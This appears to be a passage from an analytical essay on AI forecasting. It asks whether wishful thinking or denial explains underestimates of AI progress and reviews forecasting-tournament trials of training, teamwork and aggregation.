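| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of related changes) | 2.8 |
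| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and launch the product. Demirer and colleagues call these steps weak links, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI produces and the human work that follows. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 means not easily. In a simplified process with one human step, where code and human work start out equally important, the formula is

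output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code and H the amount of human work, each relative to its starting level. If the amount of code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code increases 17-fold, output rises by 26%, and adding more code would not raise the gain above 26%. Producing more software at that point requires faster reviewing.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms. AI tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

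Demirer and colleagues could not randomly assign tools to developers, though placebo tests with non-AI coding tools supported their results. They also did not cover software that firms write for their own use, where the benefits may be larger. Because software is the most advanced use of AI so far, the gap between worker productivity and final output could be wider in other industries. However, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. This easing may have begun, since releases rose by 10% with the earliest tools and by 30% with all three.

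### Normalcy bias or knowledge of how organisations work

Economists may forecast modest effects from very capable AI because they know how slowly organisations change. Many have pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. But they may also have normalcy bias, and so expect a roughly normal economy even in a scenario where the economy is unusual.

The coding studies and the lack of any large effect on GDP support the economists. The economists also seem to have considered extreme outcomes. Their ranges were wide, and they gave a one in seven chance that most adults would be outside the labour force if progress were rapid.

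Slow adoption is a better explanation for economists' forecasts for 2030 than for their forecasts for 2050. If AI could do most work by 2030 and organisations needed 15 years to adapt, growth should be much faster in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s. But the median economist expected growth of 3.3% in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s. Slow adoption alone could not explain such a small increase, though permanent weak links, an ageing population or workers leaving the labour force could.

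The economists also forecast which occupations would grow by 2030. Their answers showed no statistically significant difference when they assumed rapid progress, and were unrelated to an existing measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. They may not have thought through what the scenario would mean for each job. But each economist ranked only 10 of 43 occupational groups, so the sample may have been too small to show a difference, and 2030 would be early to see one.

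Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. A person shown decades of growth between 1% and 5% may hesitate to forecast 10%. Researchers could test this by hiding the charts from a randomly chosen half of participants.

Wishful thinking is a less likely cause of the economists' modest forecasts. Most people would welcome faster growth and dread widespread job losses, so wishful forecasters should expect high growth and a small fall in labor force participation. Economists forecast the lowest growth of any group if AI progress is rapid, and they expected participation to fall almost as far as AI experts did. The public's forecasts fit wishful thinking better, since the public expected higher growth than economists did and the smallest fall in participation. But the public also expected the richest 10%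 to own 80% of wealth, which few of them are likely to want.

Outcomes may never show whether motivated disbelief affected the forecasts. Forecasts that assume rapid AI progress cannot be scored if progress turns out to be slow or moderate, and the economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people can expect AI to be transformative and still take the obstacles seriously. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They think many heads of AI companies ignore the obstacles, while other people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from disruption.

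Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people predict that superintelligent AI will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but think the discussion should then turn to whether people can make trials faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

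This position is hard to describe as disbelief in AI, since it accepts rapid progress and makes a claim about institutions. Critics attributed an earlier version of it to motivated disbelief. In 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that adoption lags far behind invention. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replied that the essay was popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admitted to sharing that wish. The wish may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

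A better reply is that the obstacles may shrink as AI improves. Code review delays releases because people do it, and an AI system that reviewed code as reliably as an expert would remove much of the delay. In the rapid scenario, AI could review code and do most of the other steps people do now. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that patients, regulators and courts would still want a person to be responsible, and that clinical trials would still take time. Both sides have evidence from 2026, since releases grew far less than code, and revenue grew far more than forecasters expected.

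## Forecasters' written reasons and the dispute over denial

A score measures how far off a forecast was but not what went wrong, so some researchers have asked forecasters to explain their numbers in writing. These explanations are imperfect evidence, because people who reason their way to a conclusion they want, as Kunda described, would sincerely write down their reasons without mentioning that they wanted the conclusion. But the explanations can show whether an ordinary mistake is enough to account for an error, and if it is, there is less reason to suspect a hidden motive.

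### What the expert panel wrote

Murphy and colleagues report that experts on the monthly forecasting panel LEAP wrote more than 460,000 words about their forecasts in the first three surveys. Many drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One expert thought that events in the two and a half years since ChatGPT came out didn't justify expecting rapid progress in the next five. Another called the progress of roughly the same period "qualitatively immense" and thought that five more years could produce highly autonomous systems. A third dismissed the rapid scenario as "unhinged".

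Some of the slow forecasters distrusted the heads of AI companies. One recalled a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would do 90% of American coding within six months, and called it a "fantastic dud". Another wrote that Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars for years and that the results had always fallen short. Others doubted that large systems can change within four or five years, and one added that every job looks easy to people who don't do it. Another argued that a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does now if world trade grew enormously, and that the economy may have thousands of similar bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up.

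Experts who expected more from AI cited the money going into it, the competition for talent, and fifty years of preparation that had finally produced results. One expected AI to do for mental work what the Industrial Revolution did for physical work.

The bottleneck argument has held up well for the economy, as the gap between code written and software released suggests. It is a weaker reason to expect low scores on a mathematics test, which an AI system can take without waiting for anyone else to change. The panel's scenarios for 2030 described both what AI could do and what it would achieve in the world, so an expert with a sound reason to expect slow economic change could easily have applied it to AI's abilities too.

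One panel member did raise the possibility of a motive, and was torn between thinking that people had overhyped AI and thinking that humans were in a "delusional, pre-Copernican state", clinging to the idea that only our species is intelligent. This expert may still have had the bias despite describing it clearly, but had at least considered it before choosing a number.

### Low numbers that did not come from doubting AI

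Some low forecasts have little to do with AI's abilities. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained two of his in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In one, he gave a 2% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, or substantially help to, by 2027.

Mayland had read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. It recognises a solution only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026, but under these rules the institute could not recognise the solution before late 2028, so the 2% will probably prove right. For 2030, when the rules mattered less, he gave 40%, twice the median expert's figure. He was most influenced by a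 statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half away from a solution. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He suspected that some of the other forecasters had never seen the statement.

His other question was what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and he expected it to double every year:

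0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3% in 2030

Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027, less than a third of the median expert's 7.3%. He compounded the growth correctly but expected regulation and manufacturing to hold the companies back city by city. A reader could not tell from the 2.2% alone that he had thought carefully about exponential growth.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast most benchmarks well, but made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, a test based on cybersecurity contests. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents said the test was hard but did not work out what the recent trend implied. Others thought a high score would make an AI system look like a dangerous hacker, so companies would avoid publishing one. This second group may have expected AI to gain the ability and doubted only that companies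 would report it.

Another mistake came from the wording of a question. OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if a model either helped an expert invent a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and they seem to have been right. But GPT-5.2 met the second condition, so OpenAI raised the rating.

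Some respondents also carelessly overestimated AI. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, a few predicted scores above 1.82, about the highest score the tasks allow. Someone who wanted AI to be weak would be unlikely to make that mistake. Still, most of the 421 respondents gave no reasons, and a person who dreads a high score might also write "this test is very hard".

### Todd's account of his own errors

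Todd published his reasons after seeing the results, so they are less reliable than reasons written beforehand but more specific. His main reason was that he had placed many of his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software task AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. If that length is one hour today, the older trend gives about 11 hours after two years, and a doubling every three and a half months gives about 116. A forecaster who expects a growth rate midway between the two would predict about 35 hours, less than a third of what the faster trend gives.

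That forecast will be too low by a factor of 3.3 if the fast trend continues, and too high by the same factor if the old one returns. It is sensible for someone who honestly can't choose between the trends. A forecast made this way in 2025 would have been far too low by the end of 2026, even without wishful thinking. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

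He also judged small early benchmark gains by their size in percentage points. After a score doubles from 2% to 4%, someone who does this might expect 10% after three more periods of the same length, but the score will be 32% if it keeps doubling. The doubling has to stop eventually, since no score can pass 100%, but the mistake does most harm at the beginning, when the scores look least impressive.

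A third reason Todd underestimated AI's mathematical ability was that he thought solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than having new ideas. That was a reasonable theory, and many people who know the subject well held it. He says he had corrected his errors about trends by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

### What people leave out

In a later LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people whose forecasts agreed could have different reasons for them. Some thought the boom in data centres was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn companies much more money without extra staff. So the reasoning behind a forecast can't be inferred from whether the forecast is low or high.

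People are also less likely to state some kinds of reason than others. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to split the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. About three-quarters of the guests' 1,943 conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. The guests left out 42.5% of their value judgments but only about 9% of their claims about current facts. A wish is closer to a value judgment than to a fact, so one would expect people to leave it out of a written explanation.

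In the podcast study, disputes over whether AI might cause human extinction, or what it would do to jobs, were about what would happen next and what would cause it, and seldom about what AI could already do. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about the present technology but differed over how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. If optimists were in denial in Bardon's sense, one would expect them to reject evidence about present systems.

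However, technology experts who appear on podcasts may be the least likely to reject such evidence. Koçak and colleagues also analysed only what people said, and make no claim about why they said it.

### The case for denial

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who heads Unanimous AI, argues in *The rise of AI denialism* (Big Think) and *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* (VentureBeat) that the public is in denial about AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, AI was far more capable than most computer scientists had predicted five years earlier, and it was still improving quickly. Commentators nevertheless announced that progress had hit a wall, and many dismissed what AI produced as "slop".

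Rosenberg attributes the contrast to people's denial, which he calls the first stage of grief, when they face the prospect that humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet. He describes the story of an AI bubble as a "societal defense mechanism".

Rosenberg was right about the forecast, and the 2026 FrontierMath scores proved that the people who said AI progress had hit a wall were badly wrong. His best evidence for the motive is how people argue about creativity. Critics insist that machines will never be creative, and when a machine produces original work, some reply that real creativity requires inner motivation. Rosenberg calls this circular because it defines creativity by how humans experience it and ignores the quality of the work. A critic who adopted that definition only after seeing the machine's work would have chosen the standard to fit the conclusion, which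 is the kind of reasoning Kunda described.

The laboratory evidence also supports him, more than he mentions. Engelmann and colleagues found that fear distorts what people see, especially when the evidence is unclear, and Thaler's results suggest that wishes affect beliefs most when a person's identity or self-image is at stake. Being the cleverest species is part of many people's self-image, and the evidence about AI's future is very unclear.

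In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk adds examples from the press, including articles that portray chatbots as incapable of basic tasks and one author who seemed proud never to have used ChatGPT. He compares this author to a nineteenth-century priest who denounces the railways and boasts of never having ridden on one. A person who refuses to try the technology will lack information about it and look merely uninformed in a survey, even though a motive may have kept them uninformed. Giving them a correct figure wouldn't help for long if they kept avoiding new ones.

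The priest, though, disapproved of trains without denying that they ran. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar point in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, replying to Rosenberg that opponents of AI are "actively fighting" it and reject its promoters' premise. In some disputes about creativity, someone who calls AI's output slop may think that it is bad, or that it is good and will ruin illustrators. In the podcast study, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted that AI companions reduced measured loneliness but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good that people wanted. His disagreement was about values, so better machines would not settle it.

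Rosenberg is also a counterexample to his own theory. He writes that AI is "getting too smart too fast" and that he has warned about superintelligence for well over a decade. He dreads the same future as the people he describes, yet he expects it soon. So dread can't be enough to produce denial, and he doesn't say what else is needed. Some of his other evidence is weak. He cites a survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their spending on AI, but this shows only what executives expected. He also cites a finding that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from AI, which a sceptic could cite just as easily.

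Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) objects that calling people denialists spares the accuser from answering their arguments. The objection holds even when the label is accurate. A translator who hopes machine translation will fail, for example, may still have found a real fault in it.

### Biases that work without a wish

Davies and Roy-Stang, two cognitive scientists, reviewed the subject more broadly in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). They looked through lists of the more than 200 biases researchers have named and kept those that seemed relevant to advanced AI and had convincing evidence behind them.

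Several biases could make people underestimate AI. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and nobody can remember an event that wiped out humanity. People may also judge the whole field by one kind of failure in the news, or give a first impression too much weight. Someone whose first experience of AI was a clumsy customer service chatbot might take years to revise that impression.

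The same habits could make people overestimate AI. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may think AI is more dangerous than it is, and frequent headlines about catastrophe can make it seem more likely regardless of the evidence. If companies keep saying their products are safe, people may come to believe them instead. A person who hears about one spectacular success may forget to ask how often similar projects fail.

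Most of these errors don't require motivated reasoning, so the review gives as much reason to doubt Rosenberg's explanation as to worry about bias. It mainly offers hypotheses, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose ways to test them. For example, researchers could ask people when they first and last heard about advanced AI and whether each occasion was positive or negative, then check whether the answers predict their present opinions better than the occasions in between do.

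### Motives to expect too much

If motives affect forecasts, they should affect enthusiasts' forecasts too. The heads of AI companies need investors, staff and customers, who are easier to attract if they believe AI is about to change everything. In December 2024 Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's second term, which runs until January 2029. That month Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In August Hassabis thought AGI might take five to ten years.

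All four had a strong interest in rapid progress, but their dates ran from 2025 to 2035. They were forecasting somewhat different things, which explains some of the range, but their shared interest can't explain why they disagreed by up to a decade. By Todd's count, most company heads' forecasts were only a little early, so dismissing them as marketing would also have been a mistake.

People who warn of catastrophe also have something to lose. A writer who has predicted for ten years that AI will soon be dangerous would look foolish if progress stalled, and may have friends and colleagues who expect the same. A critic who has spent ten years calling AI a fad faces the same risk if AI keeps advancing, and may also have like-minded friends and colleagues.

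*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI and whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, experts who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the off-switch question, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Perhaps the experts who wanted AGI talked themselves into trusting the off switch, but it is at least as likely that experts who trusted the off switch saw less reason to wait.

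Field's own explanation is closer to missing information than to denial. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The most worried experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning. But worry may lead to familiarity, since people read about what concerns them. Only about a tenth of those Field contacted replied, and about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers.

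Those few safety researchers were the most worried group and disagreed most strongly that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. People who think AGI is near may be more likely to choose safety work, so this doesn't show that fear makes people expect AGI sooner.

### Testing both explanations

If people believe what they want to believe, those who like AI should expect it to progress faster. In the spring of 2026 superforecasters were the group most positive about AI, yet they had forecast less progress than experts in both 2022 and 2025. Wishful thinking therefore can't explain their lower forecasts, unless the 2026 figures don't reflect how they felt when they made them.

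The explanation can be revised to fit whatever superforecasters predict, so no forecast can prove it wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on it. It could be defended by saying that superforecasters liked AI because they expected it to be modest, and a modest technology is less frightening. But then the forecast caused the attitude, and the wish didn't shape the forecast. By the spring of 2026 they expected some milestones sooner than experts did, while remaining the most positive group, and someone could say that their hopes were now shaping their forecasts.

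Forecasts about relationships give a narrower test of motivated disbelief. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in 2026, 68.4% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In 2025, the median expert had expected the share of American adults who use AI every day for companionship or emotional support to rise from 6% to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. Most of these experts probably don't welcome that rise but forecast it anyway, which is the opposite of what motivated disbelief would produce. The two questions are not quite the same, though, since AI could harm relationships in other ways.

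Superforecasters have also forecast when AI will beat them on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with people's. An AI system that did so would outdo them at the one thing they are known for. According to a summary quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and no group was more bullish. Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, disputes the summary and thinks the full report supports a very different conclusion. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but that doesn't answer its objection, just as calling critics denialists doesn't answer theirs. If the summary is accurate, it is strong evidence against motivated disbelief among superforecasters, who have an obvious reason for it.

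The AI Digest respondents, most of whom feared AI and still forecast most benchmarks well, are even harder to explain by motivated belief. Under Rosenberg's theory, fear would have lowered their forecasts, while under a theory about attachment to doom it would have raised them. The two effects may have cancelled out, but honest forecasters who followed the news would have given the same answers.

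A theory of motive is useful only if someone specifies, before seeing the forecasts, which way the motive pushes them and whom it affects. Suppose that 60% of people with no feelings about AI underestimate it, and that if fear causes disbelief, perhaps 80% of fearful people do. Lena is afraid of AI, and her forecast was too low. That result is 80/60, or 1.33, times as probable if fear causes disbelief as if fear has no effect, so it is weak evidence for the theory. Now suppose that, under the theory, fear can also make people exaggerate the danger, so that only 60% of fearful people end up too low. The ratio is then 60/60, or 1, and Lena's forecast is no evidence for the theory.

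### When expecting little change is a good rule

Many forecasters who expected slow AI progress may simply have assumed that things would stay the same, a rule that usually works. If a border has a 1% chance of moving in any year, it has a 22% chance of moving within 25 years, so a person who always expects it to stay put over that period will be right 78% of the time.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three colleagues studied forecasts of this kind made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So on variables that seldom move, expert knowledge sometimes adds little to the rule of expecting no change. Superforecasters earned their reputations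 mostly on political questions, many of them about whether something unusual would happen within a few months, and expecting no change works well on those questions too. AI benchmark scores are different because they have risen almost every year.

Enthusiastic forecasts about technology also have a poor record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half of the forecasts had been good and timely, but that about 80% of those about computers and communications had been. The overall record is a reason to discount a bold forecast about AI, but a much weaker one for someone who knows how well the computing forecasts did.

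Earlier researchers found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the question of whether the latest surveys of AI researchers continue that habit or reflect real progress. The surveys' median date for machines that can do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. Only the last figure falls in the old range, whereas all three should have if the respondents had only been repeating a habit. It looks more as if ChatGPT, which came out between the last two surveys, changed their minds.

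### Responsible scepticism

Williams tries to separate the doubts of people who take the evidence seriously from other doubts. He starts with what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which consists of three claims. The first is that within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will accelerate. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. The third is that the world will change very soon afterwards, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change it.

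Williams calls himself a responsible sceptic. Such a sceptic accepts what AI can already do and doesn't call it fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could have. Williams counts Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, among the responsible sceptics. These criteria concern how people treat evidence, so a reader can apply them without guessing at anyone's feelings. Someone may meet them despite fearing AI, or fail them without having any feelings about it.

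One of his general reasons for scepticism is that very unusual things rarely happen, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs strong evidence. Suppose a sceptic initially gives the superintelligence perspective a 1% chance, then sees results that are together 20 times as probable if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds go from 1/99 to 20/99, a probability of about 17%. The sceptic would still think the perspective is probably false, but would need some other reason to discount the results and stay at 1%.

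There have been many such results. Williams cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's Claude model in November 2026. He also cites a METR assessment that found Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. This finding bears directly on the first claim of the superintelligence perspective. He thinks the forecasting record also favours the people he affectionately calls crazy over many of their critics.

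Williams doesn't think any of the sceptics' arguments are decisive. At most, the best of them show that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly, and change the world more gradually, than its most excited followers expect. They don't show that the eventual outcome will be different. He concludes that sceptics should accept that the superintelligence perspective may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions, even if the sceptics are right about the speed.

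## Randomised trials of debiasing in forecasting tournaments

Forecasters' written reasons can suggest why a forecast went wrong, but not whether help would have improved it. To find that out, researchers have to help a randomly chosen group of forecasters and leave the rest alone. The largest such trials ran from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. The questions were about world politics, not AI, and the researchers mostly tested remedies for faulty methods rather than for wishful thinking.

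### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, asked five university teams to find better ways of forecasting world events. Thousands of people made more than a million forecasts on hundreds of questions, typically answered within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. One question was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams for the later years, as Collins explains in *Better forecasting*.

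*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the trials that the team ran in its first two years. The team recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of the volunteers, 83% were men, 76% were American citizens, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training.

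In the first year, 1,593 people forecast by stating probabilities. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of training and way of working. People received no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability. They worked alone, worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, or discussed the questions in a team of up to 25.

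Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities until a question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Forecasters received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy. Leader boards showed who had the best Brier scores. The team used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those calculated in earlier sections. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

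### Training, teams and elite teams

Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes and made people more accurate in the first year, but probability training helped more, so the researchers kept only that for the second year. That year, they compared people who worked alone with people in teams of up to 15. They also put 60 of the first year's top performers, the first superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

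The table gives average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better.

| Group | Forecasts made in the first week | In the middle two weeks | In the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

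Training improved the scores of people who worked alone by 8% or 9% in each period. Teamwork helped more, and its advantage over working alone grew from 17% in the first week to 38% in the last. Team members shared news articles and explained their reasoning to one another, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. But trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week and no better in the last.

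Superforecasters' scores were between 32% and 56% better than those of trained teams, but this gap does not measure the effect of joining an elite team, because the researchers picked them for their accuracy and kept no comparable group of top performers outside the elite teams. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as it would have if they had just been lucky in the first.

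### What the training taught

The module changed from year to year but never took more than about an hour. Suppose the question is whether a prime minister who has just lost a coalition partner will leave office within six months. The training would lead a forecaster through steps like these:

1. Find a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Perhaps 50 prime ministers have lost a partner in this way.
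2. Work out the base rate, which is how often the event happened in those cases. If 20 of the 50 left office within six months, the base rate is 40%.
3. Look for other estimates and average them. If a statistical model gives 30% and a panel of experts gives 65%, the average of all three is 45%.
4. Check for common errors, such as being too confident, ignoring the base rate or looking only for evidence that supports one's first idea.
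5. Change the forecast when news arrives, and after the outcome is known, go back and ask what went wrong.

The training also taught people to project past trends forward for quantities that change steadily. Later versions added advice to learn about politics, such as who holds power and what they want.

Over the four years, trained forecasters scored 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained ones. That is a lot for an hour's training, but the absolute gain was small. In the first year, training improved the average score from 0.42 to 0.38. On a yes-or-no question, that is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from 54% to 56%.

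In the fourth year, the team asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparison classes were more accurate, while the political principles made no detectable difference. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so those who used comparison classes may have been better forecasters anyway, or may have used them on easier questions.

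Forecasters who had spent an earlier year in the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. They had seen their scores and could learn from them, so scoring alone doesn't seem to improve people's methods.

### Doubts about the gains

Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, so their scores may reflect those choices as well as their ability to judge probabilities. People who waited had far more information. In the table, untrained people working alone scored 43% better in the last week than in the first, a much larger improvement than training produced. If trained forecasters or teams tended to wait longer, or to pick easier questions, they would look more skilled than they were.

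In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model that separates a person's ability from such choices. Once they controlled for the choices, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, mostly disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

The original researchers had anticipated part of this objection. They compared scores within each question to control for its difficulty, and found that training and teamwork still helped after controlling for how early people first made a forecast and how often they revised it. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers also replied that choosing questions and timing well are among the skills accurate forecasters need. She proposed settling the dispute with a new tournament, run jointly with her critics,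 in which everyone would answer the same questions during the same period.

Both sides could be right, because they disagree partly about what counts as skill. An intelligence agency can benefit from analysts who know when to wait, but better timing would not help someone who must say in 2026 what will happen in 2035. The first-week scores suggest that timing doesn't explain all of the improvement, since trained people who worked alone did better even then. However, the difference training made in the second year was statistically significant only in the middle two weeks.

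*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares newcomers to the tournament over the last three seasons, 214 who had received probability training and 199 who had not, and finds no significant difference in accuracy. The training did seem to affect people's explanations of their forecasts, because the trained group used more of the reasoning they had been taught.

The team's own figures were also weaker for newcomers than overall. Trained newcomers scored 10%, 3% and 7% better in those three seasons, and none of these differences was significant on its own. The largest gains were among people who chose to return for another year, so the trained and untrained groups may no longer have been comparable. With about 400 people, and scores that varied as much as they did in the four-year analysis, a researcher could easily miss a gain of 5%. Training probably helps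 a little, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked in 2014.

### Averaging and extremising

The researchers also improved the forecasts by using statistical algorithms to combine them. Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers, says in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that team forecasts combined this way were the most accurate of all. The best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, gave old forecasts less weight, and then "extremised" the result by pushing the averaged probability away from 50%.

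Extremising makes sense because people often know different things. Suppose Maria and Nils both think there is a 50% chance that a government will fall. Each then learns a separate fact that is 7/3 times as probable if the government is about to fall as if it is not. Both now say 70%, so their average is 70%. But a person who knew both facts would multiply the odds twice:

1 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44, which is a probability of 84%

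The average is too cautious because it treats two pieces of evidence as one. One common way to extremise raises the odds of the average to a power, a:

extremised odds = (average odds)ᵃ

With a = 2, extremising changes a forecast of 70% to 84% and one of 30% to 16%, and leaves 50% unchanged. If the government falls, changing the forecast from 70% to 84% improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. If it survives, the change worsens the score from 0.49 to 0.71. If Maria and Nils had both read the same fact in the same newspaper, 70% would have been the right forecast, and extremising would have made them overconfident.

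These methods may do little about motivated disbelief. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a model in which forecasts improve through less bias (error in a consistent direction), less noise (random scatter) or more information. An analysis of the tournament's data with this model found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. So if half a crowd hopes for an outcome and half dreads it, their errors may cancel, but an error that the whole crowd shares will remain.

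Extremising can magnify a shared error. Suppose the evidence warrants a 60% chance that software will replace most clerks, but the forecasters dislike the idea and give an average forecast of 30%. With a = 2, the algorithm would turn their 30% into 16%.

### Small, frequent changes

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined how 515 of the forecasters who worked alone revised their forecasts on 481 questions. On average, they made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points at a time. The researchers grouped them by how often they revised and by how much. They measured these habits on one set of questions and accuracy on another, so that luck on particular questions could not create a link between the two.

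Forecasters who made frequent, small changes had an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made infrequent, large ones. Trained forecasters revised 15% more often than untrained ones, and their changes were 12% smaller. The researchers estimate that the smaller changes account for 29% of the benefit of training.

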